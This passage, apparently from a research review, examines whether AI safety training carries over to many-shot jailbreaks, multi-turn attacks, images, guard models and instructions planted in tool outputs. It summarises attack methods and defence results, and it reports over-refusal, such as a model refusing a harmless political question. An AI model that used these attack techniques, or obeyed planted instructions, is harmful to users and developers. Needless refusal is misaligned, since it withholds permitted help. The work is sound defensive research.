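Ackerman and Panickssery credit the difference to their training data, which included attacks both with and without the standard markers. They report that without that variety, the model didn't generalise beyond its training set. The length of the test attacks may matter as much. Their training attacks contained up to 49 harmful examples, or 65 insults, and their tests stopped at 48, so they never tested the model on longer attacks than it had trained on, whereas Anil and colleagues tested well beyond the training length. The flat slopes show that training can remove the effect of extra examples within the range it covers,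 but they are weak evidence about what happens with hundreds of examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on the first test set at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they worked with a context window of 8,192 tokens. But other researchers have run Llama 3.1 8B on inputs of 128,000 tokens, so if the projection is right, an attacker could supply enough examples to make the model begin to fail.

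In the only test of ordinary in-context learning, the model did as well after fine-tuning as before. It had to infer from up to 64 examples that it should label digits as odd or even. Because the training data included number puzzles with examples, a task without numbers would have been a stronger test. Scores on a standard test of conversation fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, and the model refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful.

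The clearest drawback of fine-tuning appeared in long, ordinary conversations. Judges comparing replies side by side preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%. Both models' replies were appropriate, but the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied ordinary conversations in the training data would reduce this effect.

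They also tried steering the model's activations to help it distinguish its own words from a user's. Weak steering had no effect, and stronger steering disrupted both the attack and normal learning from examples.

In the original study, Anil and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which places warnings about jailbreaks before and after the user's input. It cut the success rate of a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead cut it only to 54%. The study did not measure how the warnings affect ordinary use.

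### Length or content

Adding examples also makes an input longer, so a rise in success could come from what the model learns from the examples or from the length alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the two effects in Llama and Qwen models from 2024. They used 50 requests that models refused when asked plainly, and inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

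One experiment varied the size of the examples, so that 128, 512 or 2,048 of them filled the same space. Success depended mainly on the total length and much less on the number of examples. Other experiments replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, ordinary essays, or meaningless text. These often worked as well as the harmful examples, and often better in the Llama models. Examples from many categories of harm had no consistent advantage over examples from one, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found.

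Success typically peaked in fairly short inputs, declined, and rose again near the maximum length. *PANDAS* (2025) likewise found that more examples didn't consistently raise success in open models with about eight billion parameters. Such models may retain too little of a long input to benefit from more examples, or their developers may have trained them against attacks of a particular length.

These results are hard to explain by in-context learning alone. A model that copies compliance with harmful requests should learn more from harmful examples than from harmless ones, and nothing about compliance from meaningless text. Harmless questions and answers are a less clear case, because they still show an assistant that answers everything.

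However, the main experiments by Kim and colleagues combined filler with an instruction telling the model to abandon its safeguards. When the prompts used an ordinary instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, except near the maximum length. The experiments therefore measured how much a long context helps another jailbreak, and filler might help simply by making the model less reliable. When Kumar and colleagues added a long web page without an instruction to abandon safeguards, only one of their models became noticeably less safe.

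Results from Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning also suggest that in-context learning plays a role. Harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones at jailbreaking that version, as expected if the model learns from the examples in its context. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, so this training may have reduced the effect of harmful examples without protecting the model against other long inputs.

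The choice of measure explains some of the remaining disagreement. When Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell steadily as examples were added, but the attack success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. This is possible because a harmful answer can become thousands of times more likely and still be much less likely than a refusal. Anil and colleagues' power law describes the underlying tendency to give harmful answers, so it can hold even where the number of successful attacks doesn't rise. Developers need the success rate to judge whether a product is safe at a given context length, while the loss gives earlier warning of what a longer context might do.

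In-context learning and a more general weakness in handling long inputs probably both contribute to the attacks' success, in proportions that vary between models. Training on many-shot attacks paired with refusals addresses the first problem, but it may do little for a harmful request that follows 100,000 tokens of innocent text.

### Evidence from newer models

More recent work on agents also suggests that length itself affects refusals, though not always in the attacker's favour. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that refusal rates shifted unpredictably with the length, type and position of added text, and that some models refused much more often once the input passed a certain length. The agents' task performance had dropped sharply by the time the input reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million. An increase in refusals at that length may therefore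 result from this general decline in performance rather than from greater caution.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests whether 15 frontier models can detect harm that no single passage states. Each context, up to 64,000 tokens long, contains scattered parts of a harmful objective, followed by a neutral question that a model can answer only by piecing those parts together. A model could do well on this test and still comply with a harmful request that follows several hundred examples of compliance.

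Developers' reports on 2026 models add little. Anthropic's summary of its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 lists long context among the capabilities tested. In the safety tests summarized in Anthropic's September report, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. Neither summary gives a slope or an intercept, so the published curves still describe models from 2023 and 2024.

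## Training on text and testing on conversations, images and audio

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models, whose developers seldom disclose their safety data. In a training experiment, researchers choose the data themselves, train a model on it, and test the model before and after on a kind of input that the data didn't include. Apart from chance and measurement error, any change in refusals on that input must come from the training.

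### Four hundred requests, seven conversation tests

Li and colleagues, who derived the bound on conversational risk, also ran the most direct experiment on conversations. They built 400 single-turn preference examples from two public datasets of harmful requests. The examples had a median length of 14 words and were fairly repetitive, with only 222 different safe answers.

They trained five open models of one to 27 billion parameters on these examples, then ran seven multi-turn tests with about 4,000 items in total. Two tests replay user messages written in advance. One of these, MHJ, consists of jailbreak conversations that people wrote. In the other five, a second language model writes each message in response to the tested model's replies. An attack succeeds if the judge finds any reply in the conversation harmful.

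Li and colleagues compared their training method with seven existing ones, including supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard form of preference optimisation. All eight methods used the same 400 examples. The table shows ASRs averaged over the seven tests. "Before" means the model as its developer released it, with some refusal training already done.

| Model | Before | DPO | Best existing method | New method |
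|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56.4% | 55.0% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | – | 55.6% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 47.1% | 58.3% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the average by one point, to 58.91%. Five of the seven existing methods raised it by less than two points, so they probably made little difference. The new method lowered it to 27.14% on the same data.

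Extra refusal training on single messages can make a model less safe in conversation. On Qwen3.6 27B, all seven existing methods raised the average attack success rate (ASR), and DPO raised the ASR on one of the replayed tests from 17.9% to 40.9%.

Some of the paper's comparison figures look unreliable. The results for Qwen3.5 27B before training are identical to Llama's in all seven tests, which leaves that Qwen model without a usable baseline. One existing method's results for Qwen3.6 27B also match its results for Llama in six of the seven tests. The new method's results contain no such repeats across models.

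The existing methods may have failed in conversation partly because they added so little protection against single-turn attacks. Li and colleagues also tested two sets of single-turn jailbreaks. On Llama, the first set succeeded 18.6% of the time before training, 25.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 15.4% after DPO. The new method cut the rate to 3.3%, so it improved safety on both single messages and conversations.

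### How the new method uses the same examples

DPO scores an answer as a whole, while the new method varies how much training each token gets. It does this using two fixed copies of the model, the original and one with the refusal direction removed. Each token in a safe answer gets a score, r, equal to its log probability in the original minus its log probability in the altered copy. A high score means that the refusal mechanism makes the token much more likely.

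The method then gives each token some credit for what follows it:

G = r + 0.5 × (G of the next token)

Suppose a refusal begins "I cannot", where "I" scores 1.2, "cannot" scores 2.0 and all later words score zero. The total for "cannot" stays at 2.0, while the total for "I" becomes 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.2, which is now the higher of the two. Training gives more weight to tokens with higher totals, within fixed limits. This can strengthen the first words of a refusal, which largely determine how the rest of the answer goes.

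In the rejected answers, the method picks up to ten positions where training has so far done least to lower the harmful token's probability. At each position, it lowers the probability of that token and of others that are currently likely under the model. If it suppressed only one token, the model might still express the same harmful content in slightly different words. However, the method doesn't check what the alternatives mean, so some of them may be harmless.

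A third component penalises steep gradients, which would change the model a lot in a single training step. Developers often mix ordinary examples into the safety data to protect a model's general skills, and the penalty is meant to make that unnecessary.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered on Llama. Removing the weighting of safe answers raised the average attack success rate from 27.14% to 50.37%, while removing the treatment of rejected answers raised it only to 34.91%. Adding the weighting to DPO lowered DPO's average from 58.91% to 41.25%, with almost no extra training time. So the same single-turn data can protect conversations much better or worse depending on the training method.

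The weighting draws on refusals that the model had already learned in its developer's much longer training, and the 400 new examples may mainly strengthen them. The result therefore doesn't mean that 400 examples are enough to teach a model to refuse, and a model that starts with weak refusals might gain less.

Li and colleagues also tuned the method on Llama using the same tests they report. The share of credit passed back from later tokens had a large effect. The average was 43.55% with no credit passed back, and 40.26% with a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the Llama figure benefits from a favourable choice of settings. Similar settings worked on the other four models, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

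### Over-refusal and longer attacks

The new method raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 5.48% to 17.23%. Scores on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 1.23 points across the five models, but these tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

Developers can strengthen the gradient penalty to reduce successful attacks, but the model then refuses more safe prompts. At the weakest setting tested, Llama refused 12.15% of the safe prompts and its average ASR in conversation was 31.32%. At the strongest, it refused 47.52%, and the ASR fell only to 23.63%. One existing method led to a similar refusal rate, 11.75%, but a 59.28% ASR, so general caution can't explain most of the new method's advantage.

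XSTest measures over-refusal only in single prompts. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user asked which common criticisms of political leaders people most often make of the current president. The model refused, calling criticism of political leaders harmful or illegal. The judge recorded this as a failed attack, so such needless refusals make a model look safer.

The judge also erred in the other direction, counting one attack as successful although the model had refused to write a threatening letter. But the improvement doesn't depend on one judge's mistakes. On MHJ, where a different judge scored the responses, the new method beat the best existing one by at least 21.9 percentage points on every model.

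Protection was weakest against X-Teaming, an automated attack in which several models plan and revise the conversation. It still succeeded 53.96% of the time on average across the five models, and 76.73% on Qwen3.5 9B. X-Teaming used about 70 exchanges per behaviour, while the other tests averaged ten or fewer. If the exchanges were independent, a 1.1% chance of a harmful reply in each would produce a 54% success rate over 70 exchanges. The extra attempts may therefore explain much of the difference, but any persistent attacker could also make them.

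### Training on conversations instead

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) instead trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations, in a different paper with the same acronym, *TRACE: Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation*. They used 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones, and 600 that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment. It lists signs of manipulation, weighs an innocent and a harmful reading of the user's intent, rates the risk from one to five, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline.

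Miah and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach this format, then reinforcement learning to improve the decisions. Across seven multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 29.0% after fine-tuning and to 14.5% after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also used three of these attacks in their single-turn experiment on the same model.

| Attack on Llama 3.1 8B | Single-turn training, before and after | Conversation training, before and after |
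|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 58.2% → 22.1% | 45.0% → 4.2% |
| Crescendo | 56.0% → 31.3% | 74.2% → 14.2% |
| X-Teaming | 91.8% → 34.0% | 90.8% → 20.8% |

Training on conversations brought larger proportional reductions in all three cases. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different attacking models, judges and selections of harmful behaviours. The training conversations also included examples of all three attacks. Training still reduced the ASR on two attacks that weren't included, from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%.

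The trained model also had advantages besides conversation data. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the assessments for the training data, and the trained model reasons before every reply. To isolate the effect of the conversations, researchers would have to train the same model in the same way on single messages.

The conversation-trained model did best on over-refusal. It fully answered 93.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 92.8% before training. On another set of harmless prompts, the rate barely changed, from 93.2% to 93.0%. Training on sensitive but harmless conversations probably helped, since it rewarded the model for answering them. The main drawback is extra computation, because the model writes about 250 tokens of assessment per turn in ordinary conversations and about 520 under attack.

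In the same paper, Miah and colleagues found a second case of transfer from single prompts when they tested STAIR, an earlier defence that trains a model to reason about the safety of individual prompts. Its average ASR in conversation was 31.4%, lower than the 37.5% and 44.4% of two defences trained on multi-turn attacks. But STAIR fully answered only 62.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 44.1% of those in the other set, so some of its protection in conversation may come from a greater tendency to refuse.

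In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used conversation data without adding any reasoning. They searched automatically for conversations that led Llama 3 8B to give harmful answers, and collected those answers along with the replies at earlier turns that often led to harm. The model wrote a safer version of each reply, and preference optimisation trained it to favour the safer version.

The ASR of the team's own attack on Llama 3 8B fell from 36.0% to 1.5%, and that of ActorAttack fell from 14.0% to 1.0%. The loss function has the same form as that of DPO, which had almost no effect when Li and colleagues used it with single messages. The models, attacks and data differ between the two studies, but the contrast suggests that ordinary preference optimisation can protect a model in conversations if the training examples include the conversation history.

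Yan and colleagues then trained other models on the conversations from Llama 3 8B. Their attack's success rate fell from 44.5% to 5.5% on the larger Llama 3 70B, but only from 78.5% to 47.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. Conversation data may work best on models whose weaknesses resemble those of the model that produced it. A developer who reuses another model's conversations could leave many of their own model's weaknesses unfixed.

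### Transfer back to single messages

Training on conversations can also improve safety on single messages. Yan and colleagues tested their models on four single-turn jailbreaks that they had not used to create training data. The table shows attack success rates before and after training.

| How the attack changes the request | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords it repeatedly | 9.5% → 0% | 22.0% → 0% | 19.0% → 2.0% |
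| Writes it in a cipher | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 68.5% → 43.0% |
| Presents it as computer code | 27.5% → 26.0% | 59.0% → 48.5% | 35.5% → 31.5% |
| Translates it | 80.0% → 42.5% | 63.5% → 41.0% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

The training nearly eliminated successful attacks that reworded a request but kept it in ordinary language. It was much less effective against requests disguised as code, and translating requests worked as well as before on Qwen. This pattern fits mismatched generalisation, because the training conversations were no more likely than a single-turn corpus to include requests disguised as code.

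The training data makes the transfer to reworded requests less surprising. In the successful attacks that Yan and colleagues used for training, a misleading conversation ended with a message that stated the harmful question plainly, so the model got direct practice at refusing plain requests that followed earlier messages.

Miah and colleagues tested their training method against a single-turn attacker that invents new strategies as it goes. When the attacker had ten attempts, the training reduced its success rate from 90.8% to 38.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 95.8% to 16.7% on Qwen3 8B. With three attempts, the rate on Llama fell from 67.5% to 11.7%.

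They had split each training conversation into one example per turn, so the data included opening messages with no history. Conversation data can therefore cover single messages too, while a single-turn corpus contains no histories. This gives developers a reason to prefer conversations when they can collect them, although the results for code and translation show that the data would still need to include requests disguised in varied ways.

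### Text-only training and images

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues used unlearning, which directly suppresses harmful answers, to train the language model inside each of two small vision-language models. They trained on text alone, left the parts that process images unchanged, and then tested both models with images.

They compared this with three kinds of training that included images. Two used FigStep, a small dataset of pictures containing written harmful requests. The third used JailBreakV, a larger dataset that combines attacks from eight sources. The table shows ASRs for LLaVA-1.5 on two image tests, as judged by a safety classifier.

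| Training | First image test | Second image test | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, JailBreakV images | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Text-only unlearning did best on both tests and took about a sixth of the time. Results were similar for the second model, LLaVA-1.6, with attack success rates of 2.1% and 1.6% after text-only unlearning. This is good evidence that text training can protect models against harmful requests that involve images, at least small models of that period.

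The result is weaker evidence that images add nothing. The text data covered many kinds of harm, while FigStep was narrow, so the comparison can't separate the effect of modality from that of variety. When the images were varied, even ordinary fine-tuning nearly matched text-only unlearning on the first test. The second test used different examples from the JailBreakV training data but drew them from the same collection. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that covering many kinds of harm matters more than including images.

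The experiment also doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning on text alone, the comparison that matters most for developers who reuse standard refusal data. Chakraborty and colleagues expected fine-tuning to transfer less well than unlearning, and on FigStep it did. The single-turn experiment by Li and colleagues supports this, since its new method, like unlearning, directly suppresses harmful continuations. But most of the gain there came from how the method weighted safe answers, so suppression is unlikely to be all that helps transfer.

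Accuracy on ordinary questions about images barely changed after text-only unlearning. On general text questions, the average score from a model that predicts human preferences fell from 0.49 to 0.31 for LLaVA-1.5's answers, but only from 1.25 to 1.20 for LLaVA-1.6's. These measures probably wouldn't show whether the models refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

### Guard models and missing modalities

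A guard model is a separate model that checks inputs or answers for harmful content. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained guard models on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio, each with a safety label and a written explanation from a larger model.

To measure transfer, the researchers trained the guard on three of the four modalities and tested it on the fourth. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe inputs and raises few false alarms. The average was 79.4 on modalities left out of training and 81.8 on those included. These averages match the paper's separate scores only if audio is omitted. Including audio would give 75.8 and 77.5, so the gap is small either way.

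Leaving text, images or video out of training lowered scores on that modality by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Audio scores were slightly higher without audio training, at 65.1 compared with 64.6. Zhu, Wen and colleagues trace this to one guard trained on audio but not on text, which did poorly on a speech test made by reading a text dataset aloud. This suggests that text training helps a guard with spoken versions of the same content.

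However, none of these guards trained on text alone. Even the guard trained without labelled photographs had trained on video, which is made of images. The experiment therefore supports transfer to one missing modality when training covers three others, but it is weaker evidence about transfer from a text-only corpus.

The written explanations also seemed to help transfer. A guard trained only on labels had F1 scores just one to two points lower on single modalities. But it was less accurate than the untrained model on two of three tests that combined text with another modality, while the guard trained on explanations was more accurate than the untrained model on all three. Training on labels alone may have led the guard to rely on superficial patterns.

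Safety training that transfers well in a guard model may not transfer as well in a chat model, because the two models do different tasks. A guard model classifies every input as safe or unsafe, and labeling an input unsafe rarely conflicts with its other training objectives. A chat model receives a request for help, so it has to detect the danger without being asked to look for it. It then has to refuse despite its training to be helpful, and this conflict weakens its refusals.

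The measures differ too. A guard's F1 score comes from a fixed set of examples, whereas an attack success rate often reflects repeated attempts to find an input that works. A guard could classify most spoken requests correctly and still miss the few that a determined attacker would find.

Chat models can fail to refuse requests whose harmful intent other models can identify. *MMAligner* (2026) moved unsafe requests from text alone to text with images and found that refusals by four open chat models fell by an average of 31.61%. Two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, judged that at least 97% of the unsafe requests had the same intent in both versions.

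The paper concludes that the chat models' safety mechanisms failed, not their perception. The judges' answers show that the intent was still present in the input, but they don't prove that the four chat models, which are different and mostly weaker systems, understood it. A better test would have each chat model classify the inputs it failed to refuse.

### A single-message detector in conversation

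*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, by Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, tests a simpler kind of guard, a single-prompt detector. The detector computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make an agreeable answer more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce a characteristic pattern of changes, so the detector measures how closely a new input's pattern matches the average for a set of known harmful prompts. Sheta and colleagues kept this reference pattern fixed and varied the conversations.

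The detector's apparent performance depended heavily on the harmless conversations used for comparison. Performance was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. When the detector read three user messages at a time, this chance was 0.98 for human-written attacks against model-generated harmless conversations. It fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations with chatbots.

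The difference was even larger in practice. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the generated conversations as attacks flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of those flags were correct, because Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak attempts among the real conversations and left them in. Even so, a developer who set the threshold using clean, artificial examples would have blocked most legitimate users.

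The detector did worse on Llama 3.1 8B when it read more of the conversation, scoring 0.81 when it read one message at a time and 0.74 when it read all the user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. This explanation may not apply to other models, because reading everything together worked best on Qwen2.5 7B, though the score was only 0.59.

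The detector did worse than chance on successful automated escalations when it read three messages at a time, scoring 0.31, which means it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The attackers' messages were calm and formal, while real users were often emotional or raised sensitive subjects. Building the reference pattern from conversations instead of single prompts didn't help in a small trial with 20 attacks.

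Li and colleagues also worked with Llama 3.1 8B, whose single-turn training did transfer to conversations. One likely reason for the difference is that the detector reads only the user's messages, before the model replies. In a successful escalation, the harmful content often first appears in the reply. A model with stronger refusals can still decline at that point, even if every user message looked harmless.

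## Training against planted instructions in one channel and testing in others

Stronger refusals are little help against planted instructions, because many such instructions, like the stranger's request to forward an invoice, are harmless in themselves. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool output would be safe but would fail at ordinary work. Suppose a user asks an agent to change a password, and the website requires a code that it has just emailed to the user. The agent has to follow the website's instruction to enter the code to finish the job. It must therefore treat tool outputs as information, and sometimes as guidance, while judging whether each step serves the user's request.

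Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions by including them in training examples and rewarding the model for finishing the user's task anyway. They can't do this for every website, document and tool output that an agent might read, so it matters whether resistance learned in one channel carries over to others.

### The same text from four sources

In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) kept the planted text fixed and changed only its apparent source. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5 3B, a small 2024 model, and a set of school mathematics problems. The model solves a problem, receives misleading text presented as a follow-up message from the user, a retrieved document, a tool output or a message from another agent, and then answers again. The text offers a faulty chain of reasoning, states a false answer, or tells the model to disregard its earlier work.

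A small model gets many problems wrong without any attack, so Mishra and colleagues used a conditional ASR:

conditional ASR = (problems solved before the planted text but not after it) ÷ (problems solved before it)

Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 problems, then gets 40 of those 160 wrong after reading the planted text. Its conditional ASR is 40 ÷ 160, or 25%. The 40 problems it missed at the start don't count. A few of the new errors may be ordinary mistakes, which a control with harmless text in the same channel would reveal.

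Mishra and colleagues tested six snapshots from training that targeted planted text only in follow-up messages. The planted text succeeded 18.0% of the time when it appeared in a follow-up message and 53.0% when it appeared in a retrieved document.

Not all of that 35-point gap reflects poor transfer, because the 3B model already failed more often with retrieved documents (65.5%) than with follow-ups (41.4%) before training. If the snapshots came from the same model, training cut the ASR by more than half for follow-ups, the channel used in training, and some of that protection carried over to documents, where the ASR fell by about a fifth.

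Follow-ups are also an unusual channel for training against planted instructions, because they come from the user, who is entitled to correct the model. Training on them mostly teaches a model to stand by a right answer under pressure, which is closer to teaching it not to agree with users' mistakes than to teaching it to distrust a web page.

Mishra and colleagues also trained 3B models on the other channels. The table shows the conditional ASR for all three kinds of planted text together.

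| Channels used in training | User follow-up | Retrieved document | Tool output | Agent message | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 65.5% | 59.4% | 46.5% | 53.2% |
| Retrieved documents | 14.5% | 6.1% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 18.2% |
| Tool outputs | 20.0% | 20.2% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 17.8% |
| Agent messages | 19.6% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 18.4% | 20.0% |
| Documents and tool outputs | 11.3% | 5.2% | 21.7% | 17.5% | 13.9% |

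Training on retrieved documents alone more than halved the attack success rate of instructions planted in tool outputs, although these still succeeded about four times as often as instructions planted in documents. Training on tool outputs gave protection that was weaker but more even across the two channels.

Joint training on documents and tool outputs had the lowest mean failure rate, 13.9%, but the jointly trained model failed on 21.7% of tool outputs, compared with 15.0% for the model trained on tool outputs alone. Each tool-output figure comes from roughly 160 problems, so the difference could be chance. Mishra and colleagues make no claims about the smaller differences between channels.

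### What the 3B model learned

The training rewards a model for answering correctly after the attack, reasoning soundly and keeping the earlier steps that were right. It also rewards the model for changing a wrong answer when new evidence is valid, to discourage it from ignoring documents altogether. A further term pulls the model's reasoning after an attack towards its reasoning before the attack. When training included retrieved documents but rewarded only correct answers, attacks through documents succeeded 21.3% of the time. The full method lowered this to 6.1%, so exposure to documents in training accounts for much, but not all, of the gain.

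The trained model still read the documents. When they contained both useful evidence and planted text, the attack changed 13.8% of its correct answers, down from 58.1% before training. Attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time when reworded and 23.8% of the time when written with the defence in mind.

Still, the protection depended on cues that marked the text as a retrieved document. In a separate comparison, the attack success rate was 5.5% when the model had both the document formatting and a system prompt about retrieved content. Removing either cue roughly doubled the rate, and removing both raised it to 60.5%, almost as high as before training.

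Changing the apparent source of the text also changes its layout, labels and position, so Mishra and colleagues don't conclude that models follow instructions planted in documents because documents seem authoritative. The gap between channels without this training also appears in models other than Qwen. Three models from other developers, with seven to nine billion parameters, had differences of 22.0 to 24.7 points between their safest and riskiest channels.

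All of these models are small, and size seems to matter. One pass of training on retrieved documents reduced the mean ASR of a 7B version of Qwen2.5 from 24.3% to 9.4%, lower than any of the 3B models, including the one trained on two channels. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem also differs greatly from a harmful action. A model might accept a false argument but never send money on a stranger's orders, or the reverse.

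### Ranking instructions by source

Another approach is to teach one rule for every channel. An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by source, with the system message first, then the developer, the user and tool outputs. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a procedure in which the model starts with every possible response and works down the ranking. At each level, the model keeps only the responses that satisfy that level's instruction, or ignores the instruction if no responses would be left.

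For example, suppose a system message tells a model never to reveal a PIN, and the user asks for the PIN and for a reply in Spanish. The model ignores the request for the PIN because it conflicts with the system message, but declines in Spanish because replying in Spanish is compatible with that message.

Read literally, this procedure doesn't settle the invoice case, because the two instructions don't conflict: the agent could both summarise the user's email and forward the invoice. To act correctly, the agent must recognise that the user never wanted an invoice sent to a stranger. OpenAI's original 2024 proposal for a hierarchy included this kind of judgement. As the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described it, the model considers whether a lower-level instruction supports or works against the goals of higher-level ones. Entering the emailed code helps the user change a password,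 but forwarding the invoice doesn't help summarise the email.

Guo and colleagues built training tasks that are easy apart from a conflict between instructions, so that a failure reflects misjudged priority rather than lack of ability. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in a fixed format, and a blank to be filled with a lower-ranking message. A short program checks whether the response obeyed the high-ranking instruction.

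A second model, with no safety training, fills the blank. It tries a message on the current version of the model in training and revises it based on the program's verdict, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then gives several responses to the final message, and reinforcement learning makes the obedient ones more likely. The attacking model never changes, but its attacks get harder because it tests them against a model that is improving.

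A model could do well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

### Results beyond the training tasks

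Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in this way. Robustness, the share of tests in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average over 16 benchmarks. The model became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

The rule also carried over to harmful requests. The training tasks included protecting passwords and output formats but excluded jailbreaks, because a simple program can't reliably grade the responses. Training on these tasks still made the model better at following a policy about what to refuse. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour on difficult conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

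Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success, and let them revise their messages after each reply. Robustness rose from 63.8% for the original model to 88.2% for the trained one, even though the attackers made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). But they attacked the same types of task that the training had used, and the paper's sample tasks all put the attack in a user message. The result is good evidence that the trained model resists persistent human attackers, but weak evidence about attacks in tool outputs.

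Two other tests did plant instructions in tool outputs. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on an internal OpenAI test, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The attacks in the internal test are fixed and don't adapt to the trained model. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training. Those attacks targeted the training tasks and not tool outputs, but they show that a model can score high against fixed attacks and still have weaknesses that a patient attacker would find. Public injection competitions test for such weaknesses more directly.

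The gains also varied by rank. Robustness rose from 83% to 95% in conflicts between developers and users but stayed at 86% in conflicts between the system and developers. If the model had learned one general ranking, both should have improved, unless something else limited robustness in the system-developer conflicts.

Other results are also mixed. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trained two models only on conflicts between system and user messages, and both followed the hierarchy better on four benchmarks. One of the four, IHEval, includes tool outputs, but according to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), it supplies the tool calls and results in advance instead of letting the model act. By contrast, *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites a comparison of 37 model variants in which prioritizing system messages over user messages did not predict robustness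 to conflicts in tool outputs. This suggests that the two abilities can develop separately, but the comparison covers models as their developers trained them, so it doesn't rule out transfer from new training.

A more basic obstacle is that a model can apply a ranking only if it can identify where each piece of text came from. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes research in which models inferred the speaker from the form of the text instead of its true source. *Position, Role or Label?* reports that, in the same line of research, text imitating a model's own reasoning succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models. Such a model might have learned the ranking perfectly and still give a stranger's words the user's rank. Reliance on form could also help explain why a change of formatting made such a difference to Mishra and colleagues' 3B models.

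In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), every model's accuracy fell as the number of ranks in the instruction hierarchy grew from six to 12, although the number of conflicting instructions grew too. Real agents may read from dozens of sources that deserve different degrees of trust. Explaining the ranking in the prompt helps little when instructions conflict, according to evidence cited in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), so it is not an easy substitute for training.

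### New attack strategies in tool outputs

Resistance also has to carry over from known attack strategies to new ones within the same channel. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to build simulated software systems, such as a hospital database or a booking service. They used 60 for training and 28 for testing. An attacking model looks for text fields the agent will read during its task and plants an instruction there. The agent's reward is its score on the user's task minus its score on the planted task, so an agent that does nothing gets a reward of zero.

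In one experiment, Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B against three attack strategies and tested it on three others. The table compares this with training on all six strategies and with training in environments without attacks.

| Training | User's task completed | ASR on the three test strategies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.57% | 37.19% |
| Clean environments only | 71.98% | 28.75% |
| Three other strategies | 73.31% | 26.92% |
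| All six strategies | 74.59% | 25.45% |

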